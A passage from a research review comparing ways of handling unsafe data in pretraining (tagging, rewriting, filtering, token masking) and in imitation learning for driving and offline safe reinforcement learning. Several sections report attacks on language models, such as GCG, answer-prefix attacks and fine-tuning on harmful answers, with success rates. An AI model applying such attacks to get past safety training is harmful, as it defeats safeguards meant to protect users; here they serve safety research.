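SafeLM's developers used treated data from the start of training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, by an overlapping group, tested later starts as well. The researchers trained models of the same size that switched from only safe pages to data with rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens. They trained another model on safe pages throughout, and ran the experiment with and without tags.

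The best time to introduce the treated data depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, base models and instruction-tuned models were usually safest when the switch to treated data came after 20% or 60% of training. Models fine-tuned on math problems showed the clearest differences and were safest when the switch came at 20%. With SafeBeam, all three kinds of model were safest when training used treated data from the beginning, except against the automated GCG attack, which they resisted much better if the switch came at 20% or 60%.

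The researchers suggest that safety data introduced very early may interfere with learning basic language, so that the model picks up shallow rules, while SafeBeam benefits from as much practice with the tag as possible. Their probe results fit the claim about practice, since the activations of models trained with tags from the start separated safe from harmful text most cleanly. They did not directly test whether early safety data interferes with language learning.

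Models that switched later also trained on less treated data. The researchers point out that more treated data did not consistently make models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. But more data could help while an early start hurts, and their design can't separate those effects. All three schedules also ended with treated data, so the results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text protected refusals only if it came last.

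Early treatment seemed to help factual recall in this experiment. The model given treated data from the start answered 12.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe pages. The researchers attribute the gain to the quality of the synthetic text. The SafeLM experiment found no such gain, so it is hard to know how far to trust either result.

### Errors in the labels

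Labels reproduce the errors of the classifier that assigns them. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective API is biased against marginalized groups and that their models could inherit this bias. If a classifier wrongly flags a page about a minority group, filtering removes the page, but labeling trains the model to associate the group with toxic text. A request for non-toxic text might then steer the model away from mentioning the group at all.

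Scoring errors can matter more when the score decides how a page is rewritten. One language model that Maini and colleagues tried as a scorer gave an article about a student's motorized sunglasses a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". At that score, the pipeline would have turned the article into an example of an assistant refusing a request. The researchers chose a different model, but their final combination of classifiers still tended to score harmless pages too high, which they accepted in order to miss fewer unsafe ones.

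### Asking for the bad kind

A model that can produce safe text on request can usually produce unsafe text too. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that putting the toxic label in the prompt would make their model write toxic text. A company that hosts a model can block a special marker, but it would struggle to block every English sentence that has the same effect. If the model's weights are open, the company can't block either. This is a serious weakness for dangerous knowledge, which is why Chen and colleagues preferred deletion.

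Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* and propose a way around it. They keep toxic sentences in the text but give their tokens a weight of 0 in the training loss. The model isn't trained to produce the toxic words, but it still has to use them to predict the harmless words that follow. The method doesn't add markers between toxic and harmless text, so an attacker has none to exploit.

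Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers. SafeLM stayed safe after fine-tuning on math problems, but *Beyond Safe Data* reports that fine-tuning it on harmful requests with harmful answers raised its attack success rate above 75%. With SafeBeam, the rate was still above 60%.

### What rewriting keeps and what it adds

Adding a warning to a fact leaves the fact in the data. *Beyond Safe Data* demonstrates the problem in an invented world of drugs and their effects. A small model must say what a given drug does but refuse to name a drug that would cause a given injury. The researchers either deleted statements that lead from an injury to a drug or rewrote them to describe the injury as dangerous. An attack that supplied the opening words of the answer succeeded 30.6% of the time after deletion and 43.0% after rewriting. After harmless fine-tuning, the rates were 43.2% and 62.0%.

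Deletion was not enough either, because the model could work backward from statements about what each drug does. Also deleting the statements that described harmful effects brought the attack rates close to zero but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Rewriting also adds a lot of cautious text, which may teach a model to refuse too often. Maini and colleagues tested this on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found no extra refusals, although they mention in their introduction a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal.

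The decoding method may be responsible for some of the refusals. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, models that began training on treated data earlier refused slightly fewer ordinary requests under normal sampling but somewhat more under SafeBeam.

### Dependence on special decoding

Several of the best results need an extra step when the model generates text. Prabhumoye and colleagues put a label in the prompt. Korbak and colleagues did too, and also set the probability of the "bad" marker to zero so that the model could not switch to the bad kind of text partway through. Both measures take little computation. SafeBeam takes more, because it has to follow several continuations at once and look one token ahead in each.

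According to *Beyond Safe Data*, SafeLM's tags are much less effective without SafeBeam decoding because they sit at random positions, so a tag may come before the harmful words it should mark. The paper's own method puts a safety judgment directly after each passage and works with ordinary decoding.

SafeLM's other data doesn't have this weakness. Rewriting, refusals and moral education roughly halved the attack success rate, from 38.8% to 20.0%, before the researchers added any tags. Someone who downloads the model and runs it in the usual way can expect a rate closer to 20% than to the 8% that Maini and colleagues emphasize.

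### Separating the label from the text

When a labeled model does better than a filtered one, the credit could belong to the label or to the unsafe text that filtering would have removed. An experiment to separate them would need four models with the same number of training tokens and the same post-training:

- a model trained with harmless text from the same websites in place of the unsafe text
- a model trained on the unsafe text without labels
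- a model trained on the unsafe text with correct labels
- a model trained on the unsafe text with labels assigned at random

If the unlabeled unsafe text improved recognition or refusals compared with the harmless substitute, the text itself would be useful. If correct labels led to further improvement and random labels did not, the information in the labels would be useful too. The researchers would have to test every model with ordinary decoding and no label in the prompt, and again with any label or special decoding the method allows. To test rewriting, they would also need a model trained on the same amount of rewritten harmless text, because clean synthetic prose may help by itself.

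Korbak and colleagues compared models trained with unsafe text removed, kept without labels, or kept with labels, but they measured toxic output and general ability, not recognition of harm or refusals. Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring recognition. They trained an existing 1-billion-parameter model on another 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit pages that had failed a toxicity filter. One version used only the harmless sentences from those pages, another trained normally on every sentence, and a third gave the toxic sentences a weight of 0 in the training loss.

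Probes showed that the toxic Reddit sentences improved the model's ability to recognize toxicity, while the harmless ones did not. This suggests that exposure to forum style is not enough. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment lacked this kind of control. The version with zero weights recognized toxicity better than the normally trained one and produced much less toxic text. But those weights did not appear in the model's input, so the experiment doesn't test visible labels. Adding "good" and "bad" markers to the same Reddit sentences would test them.

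## Can a model recognize harm it was never shown?

People who would delete unsafe examples and people who would keep them disagree first about whether a model needs those examples to recognize harm. If a model learns to tell harmful text from harmless text by comparing the two, it will learn less after a filter deletes the harmful text. But if it can infer the difference from harmless text alone, or can detect that a subject is unfamiliar, deletion will have little effect on recognition. Experiments on toxic language mostly support the first view, and the main experiment on technical knowledge supports the second.

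### Toxicity filters and toxicity detection

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one property of the training data at a time. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document with Perspective API and deleted those above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also tested an inverse filter, which deletes the least toxic documents and so raises the toxic share of the rest.

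They tested recognition by fine-tuning each model to classify sentences from three datasets, including ToxiGen, as toxic or harmless. To test toxic generation, they had the models continue prompts without fine-tuning. The table shows how each model's results differ from those of a model trained on unfiltered web pages from C4.

| Documents deleted | Data kept | Recognition of toxicity | Toxic generation | Question answering |
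|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |

Recognition declined only slightly until the filter became very strict. The researchers measured it by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random toxic sentence as more toxic than a random harmless one. Most of the loss with the filter at 0.3 came from DynaHate, a dataset of sentences that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. On the fourth round of DynaHate, AUC fell from 84.2% for the unfiltered model to 75.6% for the strictly filtered one. On ToxiGen, AUC fell by less than a point.

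Each filtered model was trained only once, and the paper's two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test, so the smaller changes in the table could be chance. The 8.6-point drop is less likely to be chance, but it appeared in only one model. When Longpre and colleagues applied the same threshold to the Pile, a more varied collection of text, recognition fell by 2.7%.

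Having less data doesn't seem to be the main cause. A separate filter for writing quality discarded more than half of C4, yet recognition improved by 1.8%. The cause of the decline in question answering is less clear, and the researchers say it may be the smaller amount of data.

A threshold of 0.3 deletes 39% of C4, although other researchers classify only a few percent of web text as toxic, so it must remove much text that is only heated or crude. This may explain why Prabhumoye and colleagues found no loss of detection when they deleted about 4% of their text and replaced it. In the table above, too, deleting 2% to 5% of the data reduced recognition by less than 1%.

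Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritize recognizing toxic text over reducing toxic output during pretraining, because later methods can reduce the output. For models that will work with toxic text, such as content moderation systems, they recommended the inverse filter. They measured recognition after fine-tuning, so their results don't show how well a model would recognize abuse if simply asked. But 10,000 steps of training on labeled examples did not fully make up for what the strict filter had removed.

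Later work on toxicity has mostly had similar results. Li and colleagues' probes became slightly more accurate with more 4chan text, and Wang and colleagues found that toxic sentences improved recognition while harmless sentences from the same pages did not. *IF-GUIDE* reports that models trained to refuse often develop a distinct pattern of internal activations in response to toxic content, but models whose training suppressed the influence of toxic text "inherently lack such toxic directions". The paper presents this as a strength, since a model with little tendency to write toxic text has less to suppress. But without such a direction, a developer would have little to use in steering the model away from toxicity.

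### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested a filter that targets a technical subject. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a substitute and tried to remove it while keeping biology and everything else. They counted symptoms, treatments, virology and neurology as medicine, but not public health, psychology or animal behavior.

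A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, which works poorly for medical text. By the researchers' count, only 23% of the pages in their collection had no medical tokens, and only about half of the tokens in the deleted pages were medical. They therefore also filtered individual tokens. In "The nurse will insert the catheter after lunch", a token filter should filter out "insert the catheter" and leave the rest.

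To find medical tokens, the researchers ran a sample of text through Gemma 2, a larger model, and used a tool that splits its activations into features with describable meanings. They identified 600 medical features. They labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. Running Gemma 2 over the whole pretraining set would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels.

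They used the labels in two ways, masking and removal. Masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but excludes them from the training loss, as in Wang and colleagues' method for toxic sentences. Removal excludes them from the loss too, and also replaces each one with a placeholder in the input.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

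slowdown = C / C₀

Here C is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

These ratios are easier to interpret as model sizes. The researchers increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. After document filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model therefore predicted medical text about as well as a 330-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. After token removal, it matched an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. For both methods, the slowdown grew with model size.

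On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Scores on other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering. The token-filtered models often answered common health questions with fluent nonsense. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with masking gave "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media" as the cause. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject still has to learn to refuse questions about it.

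Token filtering also made the knowledge harder for an attacker to restore than document filtering did, though how much harder is uncertain. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, this took about 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token removal, or 2.2 times as many. Rathi and Radford's results at 1.8 billion parameters imply a ratio of almost 9. The two experiments differed in model size and in how much text the filters removed. Even 230,000 tokens is tiny compared with the roughly 20 billion used to pretrain Glarou and Jaggi's largest model.

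### Probes and refusals after filtering

Rathi and Radford then tested whether filtered models could still recognize medical text. They trained probes to classify tokens as medical or non-medical from each model's activations. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones. The gap was larger for small token-filtered models, but it closed as the models grew.

Probes have found traces of excluded material in other kinds of models too. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a probe could partly predict the virulence of influenza viruses from the activations of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, even though its training data had been filtered.

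A developer also needs the model to act on the difference, which Rathi and Radford tested in the refusal experiment mentioned earlier. They ran it with three random seeds and included a model trained with token masking.

| Pretraining | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | about twice the unfiltered rate | no notable increase |
| Token masking | slightly below the unfiltered rate | no notable increase |
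| Document filtering | only slightly more often than ordinary requests | almost as often as health questions |

It isn't clear why document filtering failed, since probes could detect the medical distinction in those models. An unfiltered model can learn to refuse medicine as a familiar subject, and a model trained with token removal can refuse it as an unfamiliar one. Document filtering leaves many medical words in the pages it keeps, so medicine may be only partly familiar to the model, and neither rule would then work well.

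The form of the refusal also mattered. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused fewer ordinary requests, although it still did slightly worse than the unfiltered one on health questions. Part of its problem may have been learning when to write a refusal, rather than an inability to tell the questions apart.

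### Unfamiliar text and harmful text

The results on medicine seem to conflict with those on toxicity, where models that had read less toxic text were worse at detecting it. Rathi and Radford reconcile the two by noting that token removal leaves some words unfamiliar to the model, which it can use as a cue, whereas toxic text usually lacks unfamiliar words.

A toxicity filter might keep a page about rats in a grain store and delete a post that calls immigrants vermin. The filtered model would still learn the words "vermin" and "immigrants" from harmless pages, so it couldn't rely on unfamiliar vocabulary to identify the post as toxic. It would have to recognize that calling people vermin dehumanizes them.

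This explanation fits the results well, but the refusal experiment doesn't establish it. If a model is detecting unfamiliarity, it should also refuse some questions about harmless subjects it never studied. The experiment didn't test this, because its ordinary requests were general instructions. The five health questions printed in the paper each name an illness or condition, such as lung cancer or diabetic retinopathy. A question that described symptoms in everyday language would give a model fewer unfamiliar words to detect.

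Another experiment by Rathi and Radford supports the explanation more directly. They trained probes to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Models trained with token filtering were about as good as the unfiltered model at separating either subfield from non-medical text, but substantially worse at separating the two subfields from each other, since both are unfamiliar to them. The document-filtered model did not have this problem, presumably because its training data contained more of the vocabulary.

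A developer would therefore have trouble getting a token-filtered model to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer questions about neurology. But the researchers ran this test only on models with 61 million parameters. The gap in recognizing medicine as a whole closed in larger models, and the gap between subfields might close too.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows that the activations of a model with ordinary refusal training can carry detailed information about harm. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify ten categories of harm, such as harassment and identity hate, from the model's activations at the end of a harmful prompt. Its average AUC was 93.7%, where guessing gives 50%. With activations from the first layer, it reached 90.3%, so the classifier can draw much of the distinction from the words of the prompt, and a model that never learned those words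 would lack this information.

Restoring the finer distinctions could undo some of the filtering. To teach a model the difference between neurology and infectious disease, a developer has to show it examples of both, and filtered models relearn a subject from little text. Questions followed by refusals would teach the model less about the subject than papers or full answers, but nobody has measured how many distinctions a developer can teach this way before the model starts to relearn what was filtered out.

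### Recognition without refusal

A model can also recognize a harmful request and still comply with it. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three safety-aligned models on a small set of harmful requests and compliant answers. Afterward, the models complied with about 97–98% of the harmful requests in one test. Yet probes on the models' later layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 97%, and the accuracy curves from before and after fine-tuning nearly overlapped.

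The researchers trained a separate probe for each version of each model, so the result shows only that the information was still available. The original mechanism for detecting harm may have changed. These models also had ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on filtered data would represent harm equally well.

A high probe score is weak evidence of safe behavior. The document-filtered model in the refusal experiment had the information it needed and still refused the wrong requests. The slightly better probes in Li and colleagues' 4chan models and the good medical probes in Rathi and Radford's filtered models are therefore weak evidence that those models behave safely.

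A model can also refuse requests without representing them as harmful, as Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model did with health questions, if their explanation is right. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to block one broad subject, but it would not protect against harmful requests phrased in ordinary language, such as one for help humiliating a classmate.

### Chess games without a check

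Marosi and Antal (2026) separated recognition from response more precisely than researchers can with text. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, they trained models on written chess games and withheld examples of check, where a king is under attack. A player in check must move the king to safety, block the attack or capture the attacking piece. Because the rules determine which replies are legal, the researchers could score the models exactly.

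In one experiment, the models read complete chess games but got no training signal for replies to check, which corresponds to masking. When replying to check, a 64-million-parameter model trained this way put 48% of its probability on illegal moves that would have been legal if the king were not under attack, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. But it ranked the legal replies well. In positions with at least two legal replies, the one it ranked highest matched the human's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% by chance.

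In another experiment, the models trained only on games in which no check occurs. The researchers then tested them on pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where the move that is legal on the first board is illegal on the second, and vice versa. A model that ignored the attack on the king and preferred the same move on both boards would get one wrong. The smallest model preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs, and a model 17 times larger did so in 78%. Normally trained models did so in 93–97%.

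So a model can partly recognize a danger it has never encountered, and the larger model did better in this experiment. But chess is a favorable case, because ordinary games teach a model how every piece moves, and those rules determine what counts as an attack on the king. Harmless text may not contain everything a model needs to infer why a sentence is degrading.

Marosi and Antal also found that the missing response took little data to teach. After they restored the training signal for replies to check, the 64-million-parameter model needed no more than a million tokens to move a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the attack. A million tokens was 0.9% of the data a new model would need to reach a fixed standard. The ranking of the legal replies did not change, so the new examples mainly taught the model to respond to the attack.

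Teaching a model one kind of response to check did not teach it the others. The researchers took a small model trained on chess games without a check and trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player cannot block. In new positions of that kind, the share of its probability on legal moves rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the share fell from 39% to 35%. Training on blocks raised it to 89%. Each figure comes from one training run, but the results are a reason to test refusal training on kinds of harm that its examples did not cover.

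### A test at larger scale

Most of these results come from models far smaller than the ones companies deploy, and a filter's effect can reverse as models get larger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering for text quality helped small models, but that large enough models, trained for long enough, did better on the unfiltered data. Those filters weren't meant for safety, so the result doesn't show whether removing unsafe examples would help or hurt a larger model's ability to recognize harm, but it does make extrapolating from a 61-million-parameter model look risky.

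Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models in their experiments, but they also suggest that a much more capable model might learn the deleted subject from the few examples the filter missed, or from examples in a prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Marosi and Antal trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, though they measured skills rather than recognition or refusal. They found that as models improved at everything else, a model with no training on a skill fell further behind a normal model at that skill but needed less data to catch up. One of their 7-billion-parameter models had trained on only 3% of the usual text about Rust, a programming language. When they restored the rest, it closed half of the accuracy gap with 2.1% of the data that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. If recognition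 of harm works similarly, filtering harmful examples out of pretraining would leave a gap that grows as models improve, but post-training could close it with less and less data.

To find out, researchers would need to train models with about 1 billion to several tens of billions of parameters on data filtered for either a technical subject or toxic language, removing whole documents in some cases and individual tokens in others. They would have to replace the deleted text so that every model trained on the same amount, and compare models that predict unrelated text equally well. They would then give all the models the same refusal training, in versions with ten, a hundred and a thousand examples.

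The test questions matter as much as the size. Toxicity questions should come in pairs that use the same words, once harmlessly and once harmfully, so that the model can't answer from vocabulary alone. For the technical subject, the researchers should also withhold a harmless topic, such as sailing. If a model learned to refuse medical questions and then refused questions about sailing, it would be detecting unfamiliarity rather than harm. The tests should also include subfields, as well as types of harmful requests that the refusal training left out.

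If the toxicity-filtered models caught up on the paired sentences as they grew, or after only a few examples, developers could delete toxic text and teach models to recognize it later. If the gap persisted at every size, even after a thousand examples, the case for keeping some toxic text in pretraining would be much stronger. Rathi and Radford's explanation predicts a lasting gap for toxicity and almost none for medicine as a whole. It would be in doubt if large filtered models handled both equally well, or if the models that refused medical questions answered questions about sailing.

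## Can a policy trained only on safe runs recover from danger?

If the car stays in its lane in every recorded drive, a policy trained on those drives by behavior cloning has no example of how to steer back into the lane. This matters only if the car leaves the lane, and imitation learning theory gives a reason to expect that it will.

### How small errors compound

Most machine learning assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of examples it was trained on. A cloned policy breaks this assumption because its actions determine what it encounters next. Suppose a driving policy steers slightly too far to the left. The car is now closer to the edge than it was in any recorded drive, so the policy is more likely to make another error, which takes the car even further from the training data.

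Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let ε be the policy's error rate at each step, measured in the states that the expert visits. Let J be the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

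If the policy has a chance ε of making an error at each step, the chance of an error somewhere in a run of T steps is at most Tε. After the first error, the policy may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run, which can add a loss of up to T. Multiplying the two gives T²ε, so doubling the length of the run can quadruple the extra loss.

The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost grows with the square of T. Ross and his colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If its error rate is 1% when the previous item is always correct, it makes about one mistake in a sequence of 100, but it can make about 29 when it has to rely on its own predictions.

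More safe data can lower ε, but it doesn't remove the T² factor. Safe data also stops helping once it becomes repetitive. In a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, a policy cloned from a human player kept falling off, and more laps by the same player didn't help because they were nearly all alike and so showed little about how to recover from a mistake.

### Corrections where the learner goes wrong

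Ross and his colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's runs.
2. Let this policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those states.
4. Add these examples to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the best policy satisfies a better bound:

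J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learners visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and u = 5, uTε is 0.5, while T²ε is 100. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole run, as when a car drives off a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain cloning.

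In the kart game, the DAgger policy almost never fell off the track after 5 training rounds of one lap each, and after 15 rounds it never did. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right up against one, a position that never occurred in the expert's runs. DAgger's policies ended up in that position during training, the expert supplied the right action for it, and they learned to get free.

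DAgger's data contain many bad states, each paired with a good action from the expert. Recovery requires this combination. A filter that deletes every run that enters an unsafe state removes any good actions that followed, along with the bad ones that led there.

Collecting these data means letting a partly trained policy make mistakes. That is harmless in a video game but not in traffic, so researchers working on self-driving cars looked for ways to produce the missing states without anyone driving badly.

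### Artificial mistakes for self-driving cars

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated views of a road from many positions and angles. The right answer for each view was the turn that would bring the van to the center of the road 7 meters ahead, so the off-center views taught the network to steer back. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on real images from a human driver, but warned that the network would then also need examples of how to recover from a mistake.

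Two years later, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described how to create those examples by editing the camera images. Software shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, which showed the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 meters to either side and turned by up to 6 degrees. For each new image, it adjusted the recorded steering so that the van would return to the point the driver had been heading for. The driver never had to leave the center of the road. About five minutes of driving was enough to train the network, which then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

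*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a paper from the self-driving car company Waymo, extended this idea to collisions. Even a policy cloned from about 60 days' worth of continuous expert driving got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

Their policy used a simple map of the scene from above, which is much easier to alter than a camera image. They took recorded paths, moved the car by up to half a meter in each direction at the midpoint, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Some of these altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. The researchers gave the altered examples a tenth of the normal weight so that the policy wouldn't learn to swerve. They also added penalties for any predicted position that overlapped another vehicle or was off the road.

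They then tested five policies in simulation. In one test, the car approached a curve off-center and at the wrong angle. In another, it had to pass a parked car. Each test had 20 variations.

| Training | Recovered from a bad starting position | Hit the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | never | about half the time |
| With altered paths | half the time | about half the time |
| With altered paths and penalties | half the time | about half the time |
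| The same, with half the weight on imitation | always | about half the time |
| The same, with no imitation on a random half of examples | always | 10% |

Training on the altered paths took the policy from never recovering to recovering in half the runs, those where the car started at lower speeds. The researchers had to reduce the emphasis on imitation for it to recover in the rest, probably because some altered paths were themselves bad driving and the policy was still learning to copy them. To avoid the parked car, the policy needed both the penalties and some training examples with no imitation. But the last policy was too aggressive in a third test, where it twice tried to pass a slow car and grazed the edge of the road.

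Ordinary tests would not have shown this. The five policies did equally well at stop signs, red lights and lane following. Bansal and colleagues also compared predictions with what expert drivers did next in 10,000 recorded situations. The purely cloned policy's predictions were more accurate than the final policy's, although it drove far worse.

### Cloning only the safe runs

These driving experiments added missing states to safe data. Experiments in offline safe reinforcement learning test the effect of deleting unsafe runs. "Offline" means the policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs, and "safe" means the total cost of a run must stay within a limit.

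*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a set of more than 75,000 runs from 38 simulated tasks. The tasks include reaching a goal without touching hazards, running below a speed limit and driving through traffic. The researchers compared a policy trained to imitate all the runs with one trained to imitate only the runs that stayed within the safety limit.

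*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) reports the same comparison averaged over all 38 tasks and adds its own method, TraC, which also learns from the unsafe runs. In the table, a reward of 0 is the lowest return recorded for a task and 1 is the highest. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Simulator | All runs: reward, cost | Safe runs only: reward, cost | TraC: reward, cost |
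|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.92 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.61, 0.52 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.42, 2.06 | 0.18, 0.58 | 0.53, 0.55 |

Filtering out unsafe runs made the cloned policies safer. Policies cloned from all runs had average costs two to three times the limit. Those cloned only from safe runs had average costs within the limit in every simulator, though they exceeded it on several individual tasks. They also earned less reward, and less than half as much in driving.

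Filtering made the policy less safe in one driving task, which had a hard road and sparse traffic. Liu and colleagues measured a cost of 3.25 after training on safe runs only and 1.8 after training on all runs. Compounding errors could explain this, because a car on a hard road drifts more easily into states that the safe runs don't cover. But this result comes from one task with three random seeds, and the average cost over all nine driving tasks in the table is well within the limit.

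One likely reason the policy trained only on safe runs did so well, even though errors can compound, is the definition of "safe". A run counts as safe if its total cost is within the limit, which is usually above zero, so a robot can touch a hazard, move away and still produce a safe run. The filter therefore keeps many recoveries, like the rule in the corridor example that deleted only the runs that ended in a fall. The runs also came from many policies trained under different limits, and Liu and his colleagues thinned out near-duplicates, so the safe runs cover a wider range of states than runs from a single careful policy would.

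The benchmark also provides little evidence about recovery. Its tests begin from each task's ordinary starting positions, and a policy can get a low cost by never coming near a hazard. A car that barely moves would have low cost and low reward, which is roughly the pattern in the driving tasks.

Some of the lost reward may come from having less data. Liu and colleagues found that most methods became safer as they trained on more runs, so deleting runs does some harm even when those runs are useless. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) controls for this by comparing selections of safe runs with random selections of the same size.

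### Unsafe runs as examples to avoid

TraC earned more reward than cloning on safe runs in all three simulators. Its cost was lower in two of them and somewhat higher in the third, though still within the limit. The method first sorts the runs into two groups. The desirable group contains the safe runs with the highest rewards, and the undesirable group contains all unsafe runs and the safe runs with the lowest rewards. It then gives each run a score

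ψ = Σ γᵗ · α · log[π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)]

where the sum runs over the steps t of the run, π is the policy in training, and π₀ is a policy cloned from all the data. The constant γ makes later steps count a little less, and α sets the scale. The score is high if π is more likely than π₀ to take the actions in the run. Training maximizes log σ(ψ) for desirable runs and log(1 − σ(ψ)) for undesirable ones, with σ as in direct preference optimization. Neither expression can rise above zero, which avoids the runaway penalties that can ruin a policy trained with negative weights.

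Gong and colleagues trained policies on each group alone in three tasks to find out which group mattered. Policies trained only on undesirable runs earned very little reward, and in a task where a four-legged robot moves in a circle, their cost was also very high. A policy that only learns what to avoid has no example of what to do instead. Policies trained only on desirable runs earned high rewards at fairly low cost. Training on both groups gave the best results.

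The ablation supports keeping unsafe runs, but it isn't a clean test of filtering. TraC starts from a policy cloned from every run, so even the version later trained only on desirable runs had probably already learned something from the unsafe ones. Without this first stage, the average reward in BulletSafetyGym fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and the cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. This doesn't show how much the unsafe runs contributed, because skipping the stage also removes what the policy learned from the safe runs. A cleaner test would clone the starting policy from safe runs only. TraC may also outperform safe-only cloning because it favors the safe runs with the highest rewards.

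### When a policy treats the unknown as dangerous

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives good reason to think that a policy can be safe without any unsafe examples. The researchers deleted every transition (a single step in a run) that had a safety cost, then trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. These algorithms had no information about cost, yet they did about as well as the best specialized method for each task, which used all the data and knew the cost limit. They had higher costs on tasks that involve moving in a circle, but the specialized methods struggled with those too. The researchers call their results preliminary.

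This happens because the algorithms are pessimistic. An offline algorithm can't check what would happen in a state the data don't cover, so it assumes the outcome would be bad. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and future rewards count 1% less with each step. A policy that stays in familiar states and earns 0.5 per step can expect a total of 50. An action that earns 1 but leads to an unfamiliar state, with an assumed value of 0, is worth only 1. The low value also spreads backward. If every action in a state leads out of the data, that state gets a low value too, and the policy turns away several steps earlier.

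Behavior cloning doesn't look ahead in this way, so it copies the recorded action even where the recording stops just before a crash. The researchers compared the two approaches in a small grid containing a key and some lava, where any run that touched the lava ended early. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key even after they replaced all the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, while a cloned policy failed.

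A policy trained with a pessimistic algorithm learns to avoid steps that are missing from its data. Deleting only the unsafe steps, and keeping the rest of the run, including the approach to the hazard, therefore teaches the policy to avoid them. This only works if the filter finds nearly every unsafe step, because any it misses will make a dangerous state look familiar.

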